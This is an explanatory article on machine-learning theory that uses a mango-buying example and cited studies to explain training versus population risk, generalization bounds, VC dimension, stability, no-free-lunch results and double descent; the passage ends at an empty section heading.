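# Training Risk, Population Risk and the Objective of Machine Learning

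## What are training risk, population risk and deployment risk?

In machine learning, the *loss* is a number that scores how wrong a single prediction is, and the *risk* of a model is its average loss over some set of cases. Training lowers a model's average loss over a finite set of collected examples. The people who train it want a low average loss over new cases, which often come from a different source than the examples did. Statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics concerned with learning from examples, began as an attempt to work out when success on the collected examples carries over to new ones.

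### One classifier, three averages

An example from *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates these terms. A shopper at a market stall in Groningen wants to predict whether a mango is good based on its colour and softness. Colour is measured from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). The shopper has kept a record of mangoes they have already bought and eaten.

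Each mango in the record is an *example*: an input x, here the pair of numbers, together with a *label* y, here 1 for good and 0 for not good. The n recorded mangoes make up the *sample* S. A *model* h (for problems of this kind also a *classifier*) is a rule that attaches a label to every possible input, including inputs that no mango in the record ever had. All the possible inputs fill a square, so a classifier amounts to a region of that square within which mangoes count as good. A simple one is a straight line across the square, with "good" on one side of it. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) is 0 when the prediction matches the label and 1 when it does not. With this *zero-one loss*, an average loss is just an error rate. (For predicting a quantity, such as a price, the usual loss is the squared difference.)

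Two more ingredients are not in the shopper's notebook. The *training distribution* P is the source of the record: the probabilities with which the Groningen market produces each combination of colour, softness and quality. The *deployment distribution* Q gives the corresponding probabilities wherever the shopper ends up using the rule. Suppose the shopper moves to another town, where the supermarket stocks a variety that is still green when ripe. Then Q differs from P. Whether real situations have a single well-defined P or Q is open to doubt, but the definitions need both:

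$$R_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value, which is an average over all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. The three lines use the same model and loss and differ only in the cases they average over.

| Risk | Symbol | Other names | Average over | Can a computer evaluate it? |
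|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training risk | $R_S$ | empirical risk, training error | the examples in S | Yes, exactly |
| Population risk | $R_P$ | expected risk, true risk, population loss | new cases from P | No; fresh examples from P give an estimate |
| Deployment risk | $R_Q$ | target risk | cases from Q | No; labelled examples from Q give an estimate |

The shopper computes the training risk by counting the rule's mistakes in the record and dividing by n. This can be done "entirely from the sample" (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The population risk can't be computed exactly because its formula contains P, which is unknown. The shopper can estimate it by buying more mangoes at the same stall, leaving them out of the choice of rule, and counting the rule's mistakes on them. Such an estimate is still an average over a finite sample, but it can be good. *Do ImageNet Classifiers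 Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) used a test set of 10,000 images, and for a set of that size chance moves the measured accuracy by about one percentage point at most (at 95% confidence). To estimate the deployment risk, the shopper would need labelled mangoes from the supermarket, and often there are none at the time of training.

### The two gaps

Adding and subtracting the same quantities ties the three risks together:

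$$R_Q = R_S + (R_P - R_S) + (R_Q - R_P)$$

The first bracket is the *sampling gap*, which most of the literature calls the generalization gap. The second is the *shift gap*. Suppose the shopper's rule misjudges 2% of the mangoes in the record, 6% of new mangoes from the Groningen stall and 15% of the mangoes in the supermarket. Then the sampling gap is 4 percentage points, the shift gap is 9, and 15 = 2 + 4 + 9.

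*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a shorter version of this sum, with population risk on the left, and labels it a "tautology". The label is accurate because the sum holds for any model and any numbers, so it cannot explain anything by itself. It is still useful because its terms respond to different remedies. A longer record from the same stall will typically narrow the 4-point gap. The 9-point gap comes from a difference between the two shops and may remain however long the record grows. If further training removed the remaining 2% error on the record and both gaps stayed the same, the rule would still misjudge 13% of the supermarket's mangoes. The gaps could change, however, since removing those last mistakes may widen the first one. A small gap does not by itself make a rule good. A rule that calls every mango bad is useless, but its sampling gap is close to zero because it does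 about as poorly on new mangoes as on old ones.

Recht and colleagues applied the same add-and-subtract trick to real measurements. They rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Models from a decade of research lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. They split each drop into three parts: an "adaptivity gap", from years of tuning models against the old test set; a "distribution gap", from any difference between the old and new sources of images; and the chance error of the new test set. (Their S is a test set, not a training set, so only the distribution gap, which is similar to the shift gap, matches a term in the identity above.) Because nobody can evaluate the distribution gap directly, they had to argue by elimination.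 Chance error was too small to account for the drops. Tuning was also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the later models most, and those models lost less than the earlier ones. That left the distribution gap, even though they had taken great care to keep the two sources alike.

### The error that no predictor can avoid

How much of the invented 6% could a better rule remove? Probably not all of it. Two mangoes can have the same colour and the same softness, and one is sweet while the other is stringy. Now and then the shopper also writes down the wrong verdict. Variation in the labels that the input does not settle is *label noise*. Suppose that at some point in the square nine mangoes in ten are good. The best a rule can do there is to answer "good" and be wrong one time in ten. A rule that gives the more probable label at every point is the *Bayes optimal classifier*, and its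 population risk is the *Bayes risk*. For zero-one loss and two labels it is

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\min\{P(y=1\mid x),\; P(y=0\mid x)\}]$$

and no predictor that works from the same inputs can go below it. Richer inputs can lower it: a shopper who also smells the mango has more to go on.

In this invented example, the Bayes risk at the Groningen stall is 3%, and the best possible straight line has a risk of 5%. The shopper's line, at 6%, therefore has an *excess risk* of 3 percentage points over the best predictor of any kind and 1 point over the best in its class. Its training risk of 2% can be lower than the Bayes risk because any sample contains a few oddly labelled mangoes. A line that happens to fit those particular mangoes scores better on the record than the best rule for the market does, without predicting any better at the market.

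The Bayes risk depends on P, so it is as unknown as the population risk, but human error rates can sometimes indicate how high it could be. Vapnik reports in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that people misread about 2.5% of the handwritten and printed digits in a US Postal database. A person reading digits is also a predictor, so if that figure is sound (its source was a private communication), the Bayes risk is not much above 2.5%. A five-layer neural network trained to minimize training risk on 9,709 digits misread 5.1% of the test digits. About half of its error was therefore avoidable in principle, and the best method in Vapnik's comparison had an error rate of 3.3%.

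### How training lowers the training risk

The shopper still needs a way to choose a line. The obvious rule is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest training risk from a fixed class of candidates. Vapnik (1999) notes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that the old statistical methods of least squares and maximum likelihood are both ERM, each with its own loss.

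The class of candidates matters a great deal. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates why with a rule that memorizes every training example. The rule returns the stored label when a new input matches a stored one, and answers arbitrarily otherwise. As long as no two identical inputs carry different labels, this rule has zero training risk, so ERM over all possible rules can choose it, even though nothing guarantees that its answers are right for inputs it hasn't stored. Limiting the candidates to straight lines excludes it.

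ERM specifies which model to choose and leaves open how to find it. A line across the square has three adjustable numbers, or *parameters*: a weight for colour, a weight for softness and a threshold. *Gradient descent* starts from some setting θ of the parameters and computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the training risk rises or falls as each parameter increases a little. It then moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction, and repeats:

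$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, \nabla R_S(\theta_k)$$

The factor α is the step size, which machine-learning researchers often call the learning rate (Weissmann, 2026, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*). The method needs a slope to follow, and an error count doesn't have a useful one, because moving the line slightly usually changes no prediction. Practitioners therefore compute the steps from a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, which is large for a mango far on the wrong side of the line and approaches zero for one far on the correct side. The three risks are defined the same way for this loss as for the error count.

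Every step of gradient descent goes through the whole sample, which is slow when the sample holds millions of examples. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) picks one example at random, or a small batch, and steps against the slope of the loss on that alone:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla \ell(h_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

Many of these steps increase the training risk, but each takes little compute, and on average they point in a direction that reduces it. An *epoch* is one full pass through the sample, so ten epochs use each mango ten times. For neural networks, finding the exact minimum of the training risk is intractable, and SGD only approximates ERM.

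### The goal and its stand-in

The usual reason to expect a low population risk from a low training risk is the assumption that examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every mango, recorded or future, is a separate draw from the same P. Independence fails if the shopper fills half the notebook from a single crate. Identical distribution fails if the stall changes supplier halfway through, and it fails between training and use whenever Q differs from P. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the assumption as a substantial one about the uniformity of nature. If it holds, and the shopper fixed the rule before looking at the record, then the rule's error rate on the record is an average of n independent draws and settles towards the population risk as n grows.

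But that argument requires a rule fixed beforehand, and the shopper used the record to choose the rule. If 1,024 rules each answer by tossing a coin, and all of them are tried on ten mangoes, on average one rule gets all ten right. Its training risk is 0% and its population risk is 50%, and ERM selects it.

The theory started with this difficulty. Bernoulli's theorem says that the frequency of one event approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studied when this happens across an entire class of events at once, so that the largest gap between frequency and probability in the class shrinks to zero. If each event is "this rule makes a mistake", its frequency is the rule's training risk and its probability is the rule's population risk. A guarantee that covers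 every rule in the class also covers whichever rule is selected in training. Such a guarantee holds for some classes and not for others, and the conditions that separate them became the core of the classical theory.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of these results by July 1966, announced them in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards the 1968 note as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. The note mentions learning algorithms, and he writes that Vapnik and Chervonenkis already wanted the result in order to construct them. Learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow.

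Writing later for neural-network researchers, Vapnik stated the problem in the form that textbooks have kept. The goal is to minimize the population risk over a class of models, but the distribution P is unknown, so the learner minimizes the training risk instead. This assumes that the model with the lowest training risk will have a population risk close to the lowest in the class. Other texts describe the same structure in different words. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the training risk a "proxy", and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* calls minimizing it a "surrogate problem". *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) calls the population risk the "learning objective" and warns that minimizing the training risk does not guarantee good performance on unseen data. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*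 (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2018) states that population risk is "always of primary interest", but that learning algorithms "only have access to the empirical risk".

No step of a training run uses the population risk, although textbooks call a low population risk the goal of training. At each step, the computer fetches the colour, softness and label of one recorded mango, computes a prediction, a loss and a slope, and changes three parameters. The inputs to these operations are recorded examples and current parameters. The population risk could not be an input, because evaluating it would require P. If the shopper holds some mangoes back as a check, that adds a second finite average, which is still not the population risk. If two markets with quite different mangoes happened to fill two notebooks with exactly the same entries, training from the same starting parameters and with the same random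 order would produce the same line for both, although that line might misjudge 6% of the mangoes at one market and 30% at the other.

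## When does minimizing training risk guarantee low population risk?

Since no training run uses the population risk, any assurance about it has to come from a theorem that ties the two risks together. For a rule that the shopper fixed before looking at the record, say one from a cookbook, the law of large numbers provides the tie: the error rate on the record settles on the population risk as n grows. *Hoeffding's inequality* adds a rate, for any loss between 0 and 1:

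$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|R_S(h) - R_P(h)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 mangoes, the cookbook rule's error rate on the record is within 1.4 percentage points of its population risk with probability at least 95%. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the market or the shape of P.

### Why the best fit looks better than it is

The inequality no longer applies once the shopper picks a rule because it fits the record. Every rule has some misleading samples, on which it makes far fewer mistakes than it usually would. These samples are rare for any single rule, but different rules have different ones, so a shopper who compares many rules on one record and keeps the best is likely to pick a rule for which that record is misleading.

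The coin-tossing rules of the previous section show this effect, and it persists on a longer record. If 100 of them are tested on 100 examples, each makes 50 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 counts is typically about two and a half standard deviations below the average, so the best classifier appears to err only 37 to 38% of the time. On 100 fresh examples it makes about 50 mistakes, so selection alone produced a sampling gap of about 12 percentage points.

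The same optimism affects every class of models. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, use a short argument for it. On any sample, the lowest training risk in the class is no higher than the training risk of any particular model h. Averaged over all samples, the training risk of that fixed h equals its population risk. So the expected minimum is no higher than the population risk of h, and since h could be any model in the class, it is no higher than that of the best one. The model ĥ that ERM selects cannot have a lower population risk than the best in the class either, which puts the best model between the two averages:

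$$\mathbb{E}[R_S(\hat h)] \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} R_P(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R_P(\hat h)]$$

The training risk of the selected model is therefore too low on average. A guarantee needs to limit how much too low.

### A bound for a finite class

The standard remedy is to ask for more than Hoeffding's inequality offers: a sample on which *every* model in the class H has a small gap at once. If H is finite, the *union bound* gets there in one step. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each model's gap exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), so the probability that any model's gap exceeds ε is at most |H| times that, where |H| is the number of models. Setting this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

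$$|R_S(h) - R_P(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. With one model this margin would be 1.4 points, and with a trillion it would be 4. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Halving the margin for a given number of models takes four times as many examples.

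The bound turns ERM into a sensible rule. Write ε for the right-hand side and h* for the model in H with the lowest population risk. Then

$$R_P(\hat h) \le R_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon \le R_S(h^*) + \varepsilon \le R_P(h^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps use the bound, once for ĥ and once for h*. Only the middle step uses minimization. Since ĥ has the lowest training risk in the class, its training risk is no higher than that of h*. In the example with a million models, the population risk of ĥ is at most 6 points above the best in its class. A similar guarantee holds even if the optimizer doesn't reach the minimum. If SGD stops at a training risk one tenth of a point above it, the bound on excess risk rises by one tenth of a point.

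When the selected model makes no mistakes on the sample, the guarantee is much tighter. A model whose population risk exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The union bound then gives a population risk of at most ln(|H|/δ)/n. With the same million models and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.17%.

A neural network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has at most 2^32,000,000 different settings, so the class is finite and the finite-class bound applies. With 50,000 training examples, the right-hand side is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it carries no information. It would take about 11 million examples to bring it down to 100%, and about 12 billion to reach the 3 points of the earlier example. We can't tell from a vacuous bound whether the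 network's sampling gap is large or small.

### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

Counting stored bits is a crude way to measure the size of a class. Mathematically, infinitely many straight lines cross the mango square, so the finite-class bound gives no guarantee. But many of those lines divide the recorded mangoes in the same way and so have the same training risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the ways a class can label a finite set of points rather than the models themselves.

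A class *shatters* a set of points if its models can produce every possible labelling of them. Lines shatter three mangoes that don't lie in a row, because for each of the eight ways to label them good or bad, some line produces that labelling. Lines can't shatter any set of four mangoes. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, so it is 3 for lines in the square. For linear rules on inputs with d features, it is d + 1.

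Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension v, the number of labellings that the class can produce grows only as a power of n, and no longer doubles with every added example. Vapnik gives a bound in which the factor (2en/v)^v stands where |H| stood before (e is the base of natural logarithms). The 2 is a trace of the proof, which replaces the unknown population risk by the error rate on an imagined second sample of the same size, so that only 2n points matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

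$$R_P(h) < R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{v\,(\ln(2n/v) + 1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For straight lines, 10,000 mangoes and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 6 points, although the class is infinite.

The general property behind such bounds is *uniform convergence*. A class has it if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size, the same for every distribution P, beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's training and population risks differ by at most ε. By the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*, a class of two-label classifiers has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for ERM, given enough data, to come close to the lowest population risk in the class with high probability for every P.

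VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but a class with few parameters can still have a high VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the standard example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points. They also stress that the theorem concerns the class rather than its individual members, so a small collection of very complicated classifiers has the same guarantee as an equally small collection of simple ones.

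### Structural risk minimization

A model can come close to the best in its class and still have high population risk if the best one is poor. Suppose that at another market the good mangoes form a rounded patch in the middle of the colour–softness square. No straight line separates them well from the bad ones. A class of curves would contain better classifiers, but its VC dimension would be higher, so the guarantee would have a wider margin.

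Vapnik proposed *structural risk minimization* (SRM) for this choice. The learner arranges the candidates in nested classes of increasing VC dimension, finds the lowest training risk in each, adds the margin for that class, and selects the class with the lowest sum. To cover several classes at once, the learner divides the failure probability among them. The table applies this method to 10,000 mangoes with a total δ of 0.05, using Vapnik's margin and invented training risks.

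| Boundary | VC dimension | Lowest training risk | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 12.0% | 5.8 | 17.8% |
| Quadratic curve | 6 | 6.0% | 7.7 | 13.7% |
| Cubic curve | 10 | 5.0% | 9.5 | 14.5% |
| Quartic curve | 15 | 4.5% | 11.3 | 15.8% |

ERM over all the curves selects the quartic. SRM selects the quadratic, and with probability at least 95% that curve misjudges at most 13.7% of new mangoes from the same market. Vapnik calls the sum the "guaranteed risk". A computer can evaluate it because it depends only on the training risk, the VC dimension, n and δ. SRM thus minimizes an upper limit on the population risk without evaluating the population risk itself. However, the model with the lowest limit need not have the lowest population risk, and the quartic might well predict better than the quadratic.

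Vapnik counted *weight decay* as a form of SRM. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training risk, so each penalty strength corresponds to a class of networks with limited weights. On the postal digits, plain minimization of training risk gave 5.1% errors. With the same architecture, training that included a form of weight decay gave 4.1%, and a method that smoothed the input images gave 3.95%. One percentage point is about 20 of the 2,007 test digits, so these differences are modest evidence. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, designers of learning algorithms rarely compute the bounds, which are loose because they have to hold for the worst possible P, but designers have kept adding a penalty to the training risk.

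### Stability

A guarantee can also come from the learning procedure, without any count of the models it might have chosen. Its basis is how much the result depends on any one example. Feldman and Vondrak state the definition, which comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002). A procedure A has *uniform stability* γ if exchanging one example in the sample never changes the loss of the resulting model on any case z by more than γ:

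$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \gamma$$

Here S and S' are any two samples that differ in a single example. The expected sampling gap of such a procedure is at most γ. Suppose the shopper trains a rule on the full record, then replaces one recorded mango with a fresh one from the same stall and trains again. The first rule was not trained on the fresh mango, so its expected loss on that mango is the expected population risk. The second rule was trained on it, so its expected loss there is the expected training risk. The expected sampling gap is the difference between these two expected losses. Since the two records differ in one entry, the two rules' losses on the fresh mango differ by at most γ, and so the expected gap is also at most γ.

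The memorizing rule from the previous section fails this test badly. If a mango is removed from its store, the rule's answer for that mango goes from certainly right to arbitrary. ERM passes if the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of the parameters, like a bowl. In that case γ is at most 4L²/(μn), where μ is the least curvature of the loss and L is its steepest slope. One example contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so exchanging it can tilt the bowl only slightly, and the curvature keeps the lowest point from moving far. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, γ is at most 0.004. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

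If a loss is convex but too flat, a weight-decay penalty can add the needed curvature. A stronger penalty makes γ smaller but also pulls the model away from the best fit. With an extreme penalty, the learned rule ignores the data, so it is perfectly stable but useless. A penalty that shrinks like 1/√n keeps both γ and the loss of fit at the order of 1/√n, the same rate as in the finite-class bound. This argument doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is usually not convex in the weights.

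VC dimension also does not determine which convex problems are learnable. *Distribution Free M-estimation* (Areces and Duchi, 2026) characterizes the convex problems that a learner can solve with no assumption about P. Its conditions differ from the classical ones for learnability, and they do not require a limit on the steepness of the loss, such as the bound L above.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

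All these guarantees hold for every P. In the 1990s, however, Wolpert and Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any general reason to prefer one learning algorithm to another. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. An algorithm sees the labels of six kinds and predicts the other two, which can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and both wrong under the last, so its error rate averaged over the four is 50%. This average is the same for ERM and for "anti-ERM", which selects the model with the *highest* training risk.

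Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every labelling the same weight. That amounts to assuming that the six known kinds carry no information about the other two, which would make learning impossible, and Wolpert did not adequately justify the assumption. A weaker theorem, which doesn't need this assumption, is that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly on some distribution where another algorithm does well. In the textbook version, the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, and the first algorithm has an expected population risk of at least 25% while the other has zero.

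Defenders of ERM accept Wolpert's theorem but deny that it undermines ERM. ERM takes both data and a class of models as input. The class carries the assumptions about the problem, so ERM can only be asked to do well relative to the class it is given. For a finite class H and n training examples, ERM's expected population risk is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)) above that of the best model in the class. By the same proof, anti-ERM, which picks the model with the highest training risk, has an expected population risk at most that far below the worst model's. With a million models and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2.6 percentage points. If the best model errs 5% of the time and the worst 95%, ERM errs at most 7.6% of the time on average and anti-ERM at least 92.4%. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which weights all problems equally. Under that weighting and with enough data, the best and worst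 models in a class chosen beforehand can both be expected to err close to half the time, so ERM can gain almost nothing by choosing among them.

The reply works well for ERM with a small class. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, someone still has to justify the class and the i.i.d. assumption, which leads back to Hume's problem of why past experience should guide the future. They concede more for deep learning, where a large network can represent almost any function. The class therefore reveals little about what the designers assume, and the outcome depends on which of many equally well-fitting models SGD reaches.

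### What the guarantees license

Choosing the model with the lowest training risk will, with high probability, give a population risk close to the lowest in the class if the examples are independent draws from P, the learner fixed the class before seeing them, and the class has a small capacity for the size of the sample. In the theorems that show this, low training risk matters only as a means to low population risk, and some procedures reach a low population risk without it.

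We can use training risk to tell whether a class contains a good model, but only for limited classes. Müller and colleagues show that if no model in the class fits the sample perfectly, the lowest training risk gives a positive lower limit on the population risk of the best model. With 95% confidence, the simplest such limit is one twentieth of the lowest training risk. But if the class can perfectly fit samples far larger than n², where n is the number of training examples (so far more than 100 million for n = 10,000), no method that works for every data distribution P can give a useful lower limit. Held-out data can still show how well the selected model does, but not whether the class contains a much better one.

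When these conditions fail, the theorems don't establish whether minimizing training risk will give low population risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution P, but a much richer class may still do well on the particular distributions found in practice. Large neural networks, for example, can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, yet they often predict well when trained on the true labels.

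## How can a model fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well?

Before 2016, researchers usually explained the small sampling gaps of large neural networks by saying that the architecture, or a penalty such as weight decay, limited the networks' capacity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations by changing the labels and keeping everything else the same.

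### The random-label experiment

They used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten classes, and gave every image a label drawn at random from the ten. They then trained standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones, with the same SGD settings. These are the results without weight decay or any other explicit regularization:

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
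|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Random labels carry no information about new images, so the test accuracy in the last column is what guessing would achieve. The training accuracy was surprising. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor, and networks still reached zero training error when random noise replaced the image pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

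Regularization improved predictions, but the networks could still predict far better than chance without it. With weight decay, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and altered copies of the images, the ImageNet network reached 77.8% test accuracy on the true labels. Without any of these it reached 59.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularization also didn't reliably prevent memorization. Most of the networks fitted random labels with weight decay turned on, although AlexNet did not.

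Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training data perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing as more labels were randomized. At intermediate levels, test error was still below 90%, so the networks had learned something true about the images while also memorizing many wrong labels.

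The small Inception network had a sampling gap of about 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and about 90 when trained on random ones. The architecture, number of examples and training procedure were the same in both runs, so a classical bound that depends only on the model class, the sample size and the procedure has to cover both, and can't be lower than about 90 points. This applies to bounds based on VC dimension and to those based on uniform stability. The stability constant γ doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so it must be at least about 0.9 for this network even when the labels are true.

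### Why bounds on the gap fail

A bound that also takes the labels into account could in principle tell the two runs apart. But label noise creates a difficulty for any bound on the gap. Suppose that colour and softness fully determine whether a mango is good, and that the shopper writes down the wrong verdict with probability q, independently each time. If q is below one half, the Bayes risk is q. A rule that interpolates the record has a training risk of zero, and its population risk can't be below q, so

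$$R_P(h) - R_S(h) \ge q$$

however large the sample is. With q = 10%, the gap is at least 10 points after a hundred mangoes and after a billion.

A rule with this gap can still predict very well. An interpolating rule with a population risk of 10.1% has a sampling gap of 10.1 points, but it is only 0.1 points worse than the best possible predictor. A bound on the gap would have to be accurate to a fraction of a point to show this. A bound that is twice the true gap guarantees only that the population risk is at most about 20%, which doesn't distinguish this rule from one with an excess risk of 10 points. Classical bounds are seldom accurate to within a factor of two.

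Uniform convergence is incompatible with interpolating noise. If a class has finite VC dimension, then once the sample is large enough, the gap of every model in it falls below q and, with high probability, no model in the class fits all the noisy labels. A procedure that keeps interpolating as the sample grows must therefore use a class that has infinite VC dimension or grows with the sample. This doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem of the previous section. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem leaves open why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

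Nagarajan and Kolter found a further problem, which arises even when all the labels are correct. For *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), they trained five-layer networks on different numbers m of handwritten digits until the networks classified 99% of them correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43. Two recent bounds, both based on the size of the weights, *grew* at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more digits to fit. (The experiment used one example per SGD step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.)

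Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when it is applied only to models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this in three settings they constructed, one with a linear classifier and two with different kinds of neural network. They considered only classifiers that gradient descent produces and whose population risk is at most a small ε. Even for this set, a two-sided bound, which limits the difference between training risk and population risk in both directions, is at least about 1 − ε.

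Even a set of good classifiers can have a bound this bad. Their population risks are all close to zero, so a difference near 1 requires a training risk near 1. This means that, for a non-negligible share of samples, the set contains a classifier that misclassifies almost every example in the sample. That classifier comes from training on a different sample. It is right almost everywhere, but its boundary has microscopic irregularities that happen to lie where the examples are. Its training risk is far above its population risk, which is harmless, but a two-sided bound has to cover differences in both directions.

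In these settings, two-sided uniform convergence can't explain why the trained models predict well. PAC-Bayesian bounds are usually one-sided, but they are nearly vacuous there too. Because the settings are constructed examples, they cast doubt on such explanations for practical networks but don't refute them. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work for training with weight decay. The result also doesn't rule out theories that calculate the excess risk directly instead of bounding the gap.

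### Double descent

The trade-off behind structural risk minimization suggests a U-shaped curve, with population risk first falling and then rising as the class of models grows. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues studied classes larger than the size at which models begin to interpolate and found that the risk fell again. They named this shape *double descent*. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), they observed it in random forests, linear models with randomly generated features, and two-layer networks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces the behaviour back to work by Opper in 1995.

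Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes training ResNet-18 networks, a standard image-recognition design, for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Double descent appeared both as the networks got larger and as training got longer.

The peak lies where the model can only just fit the sample, and linear regression shows why. Suppose a sample has n = 100 examples, each with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Least squares has a single solution when there are fewer features than examples, but when there are more, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the sample exactly. The usual choice is then the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. A standard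 calculation shows that noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the excess risk over the best linear rule when d is below n − 1, and σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1.

| Features d | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk from noise, in units of σ² | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At d = 100, exactly one setting of the weights fits the sample. Because there are barely enough features to reproduce every error in the labels, some of these weights are usually very large, which makes predictions for new cases poor. With more features, much smaller weights are enough to fit the sample.

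*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* shows the same peak when the number of features is fixed and the sample size grows instead. In the 200-feature case, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the contribution of noise from about 1.0σ² to 21σ².

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) objects to using the number of parameters as the horizontal axis of these plots, since it is only one way to measure complexity. For several non-neural methods, a different measure restores the old U-shaped curve. The practical importance of double descent is also in doubt. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that researchers no longer expect it when training includes common techniques such as early stopping. These objections concern how to interpret the curve. Some interpolating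 models still predict far better than others, and better than the models at the peak.

### How linear regression hides the noise

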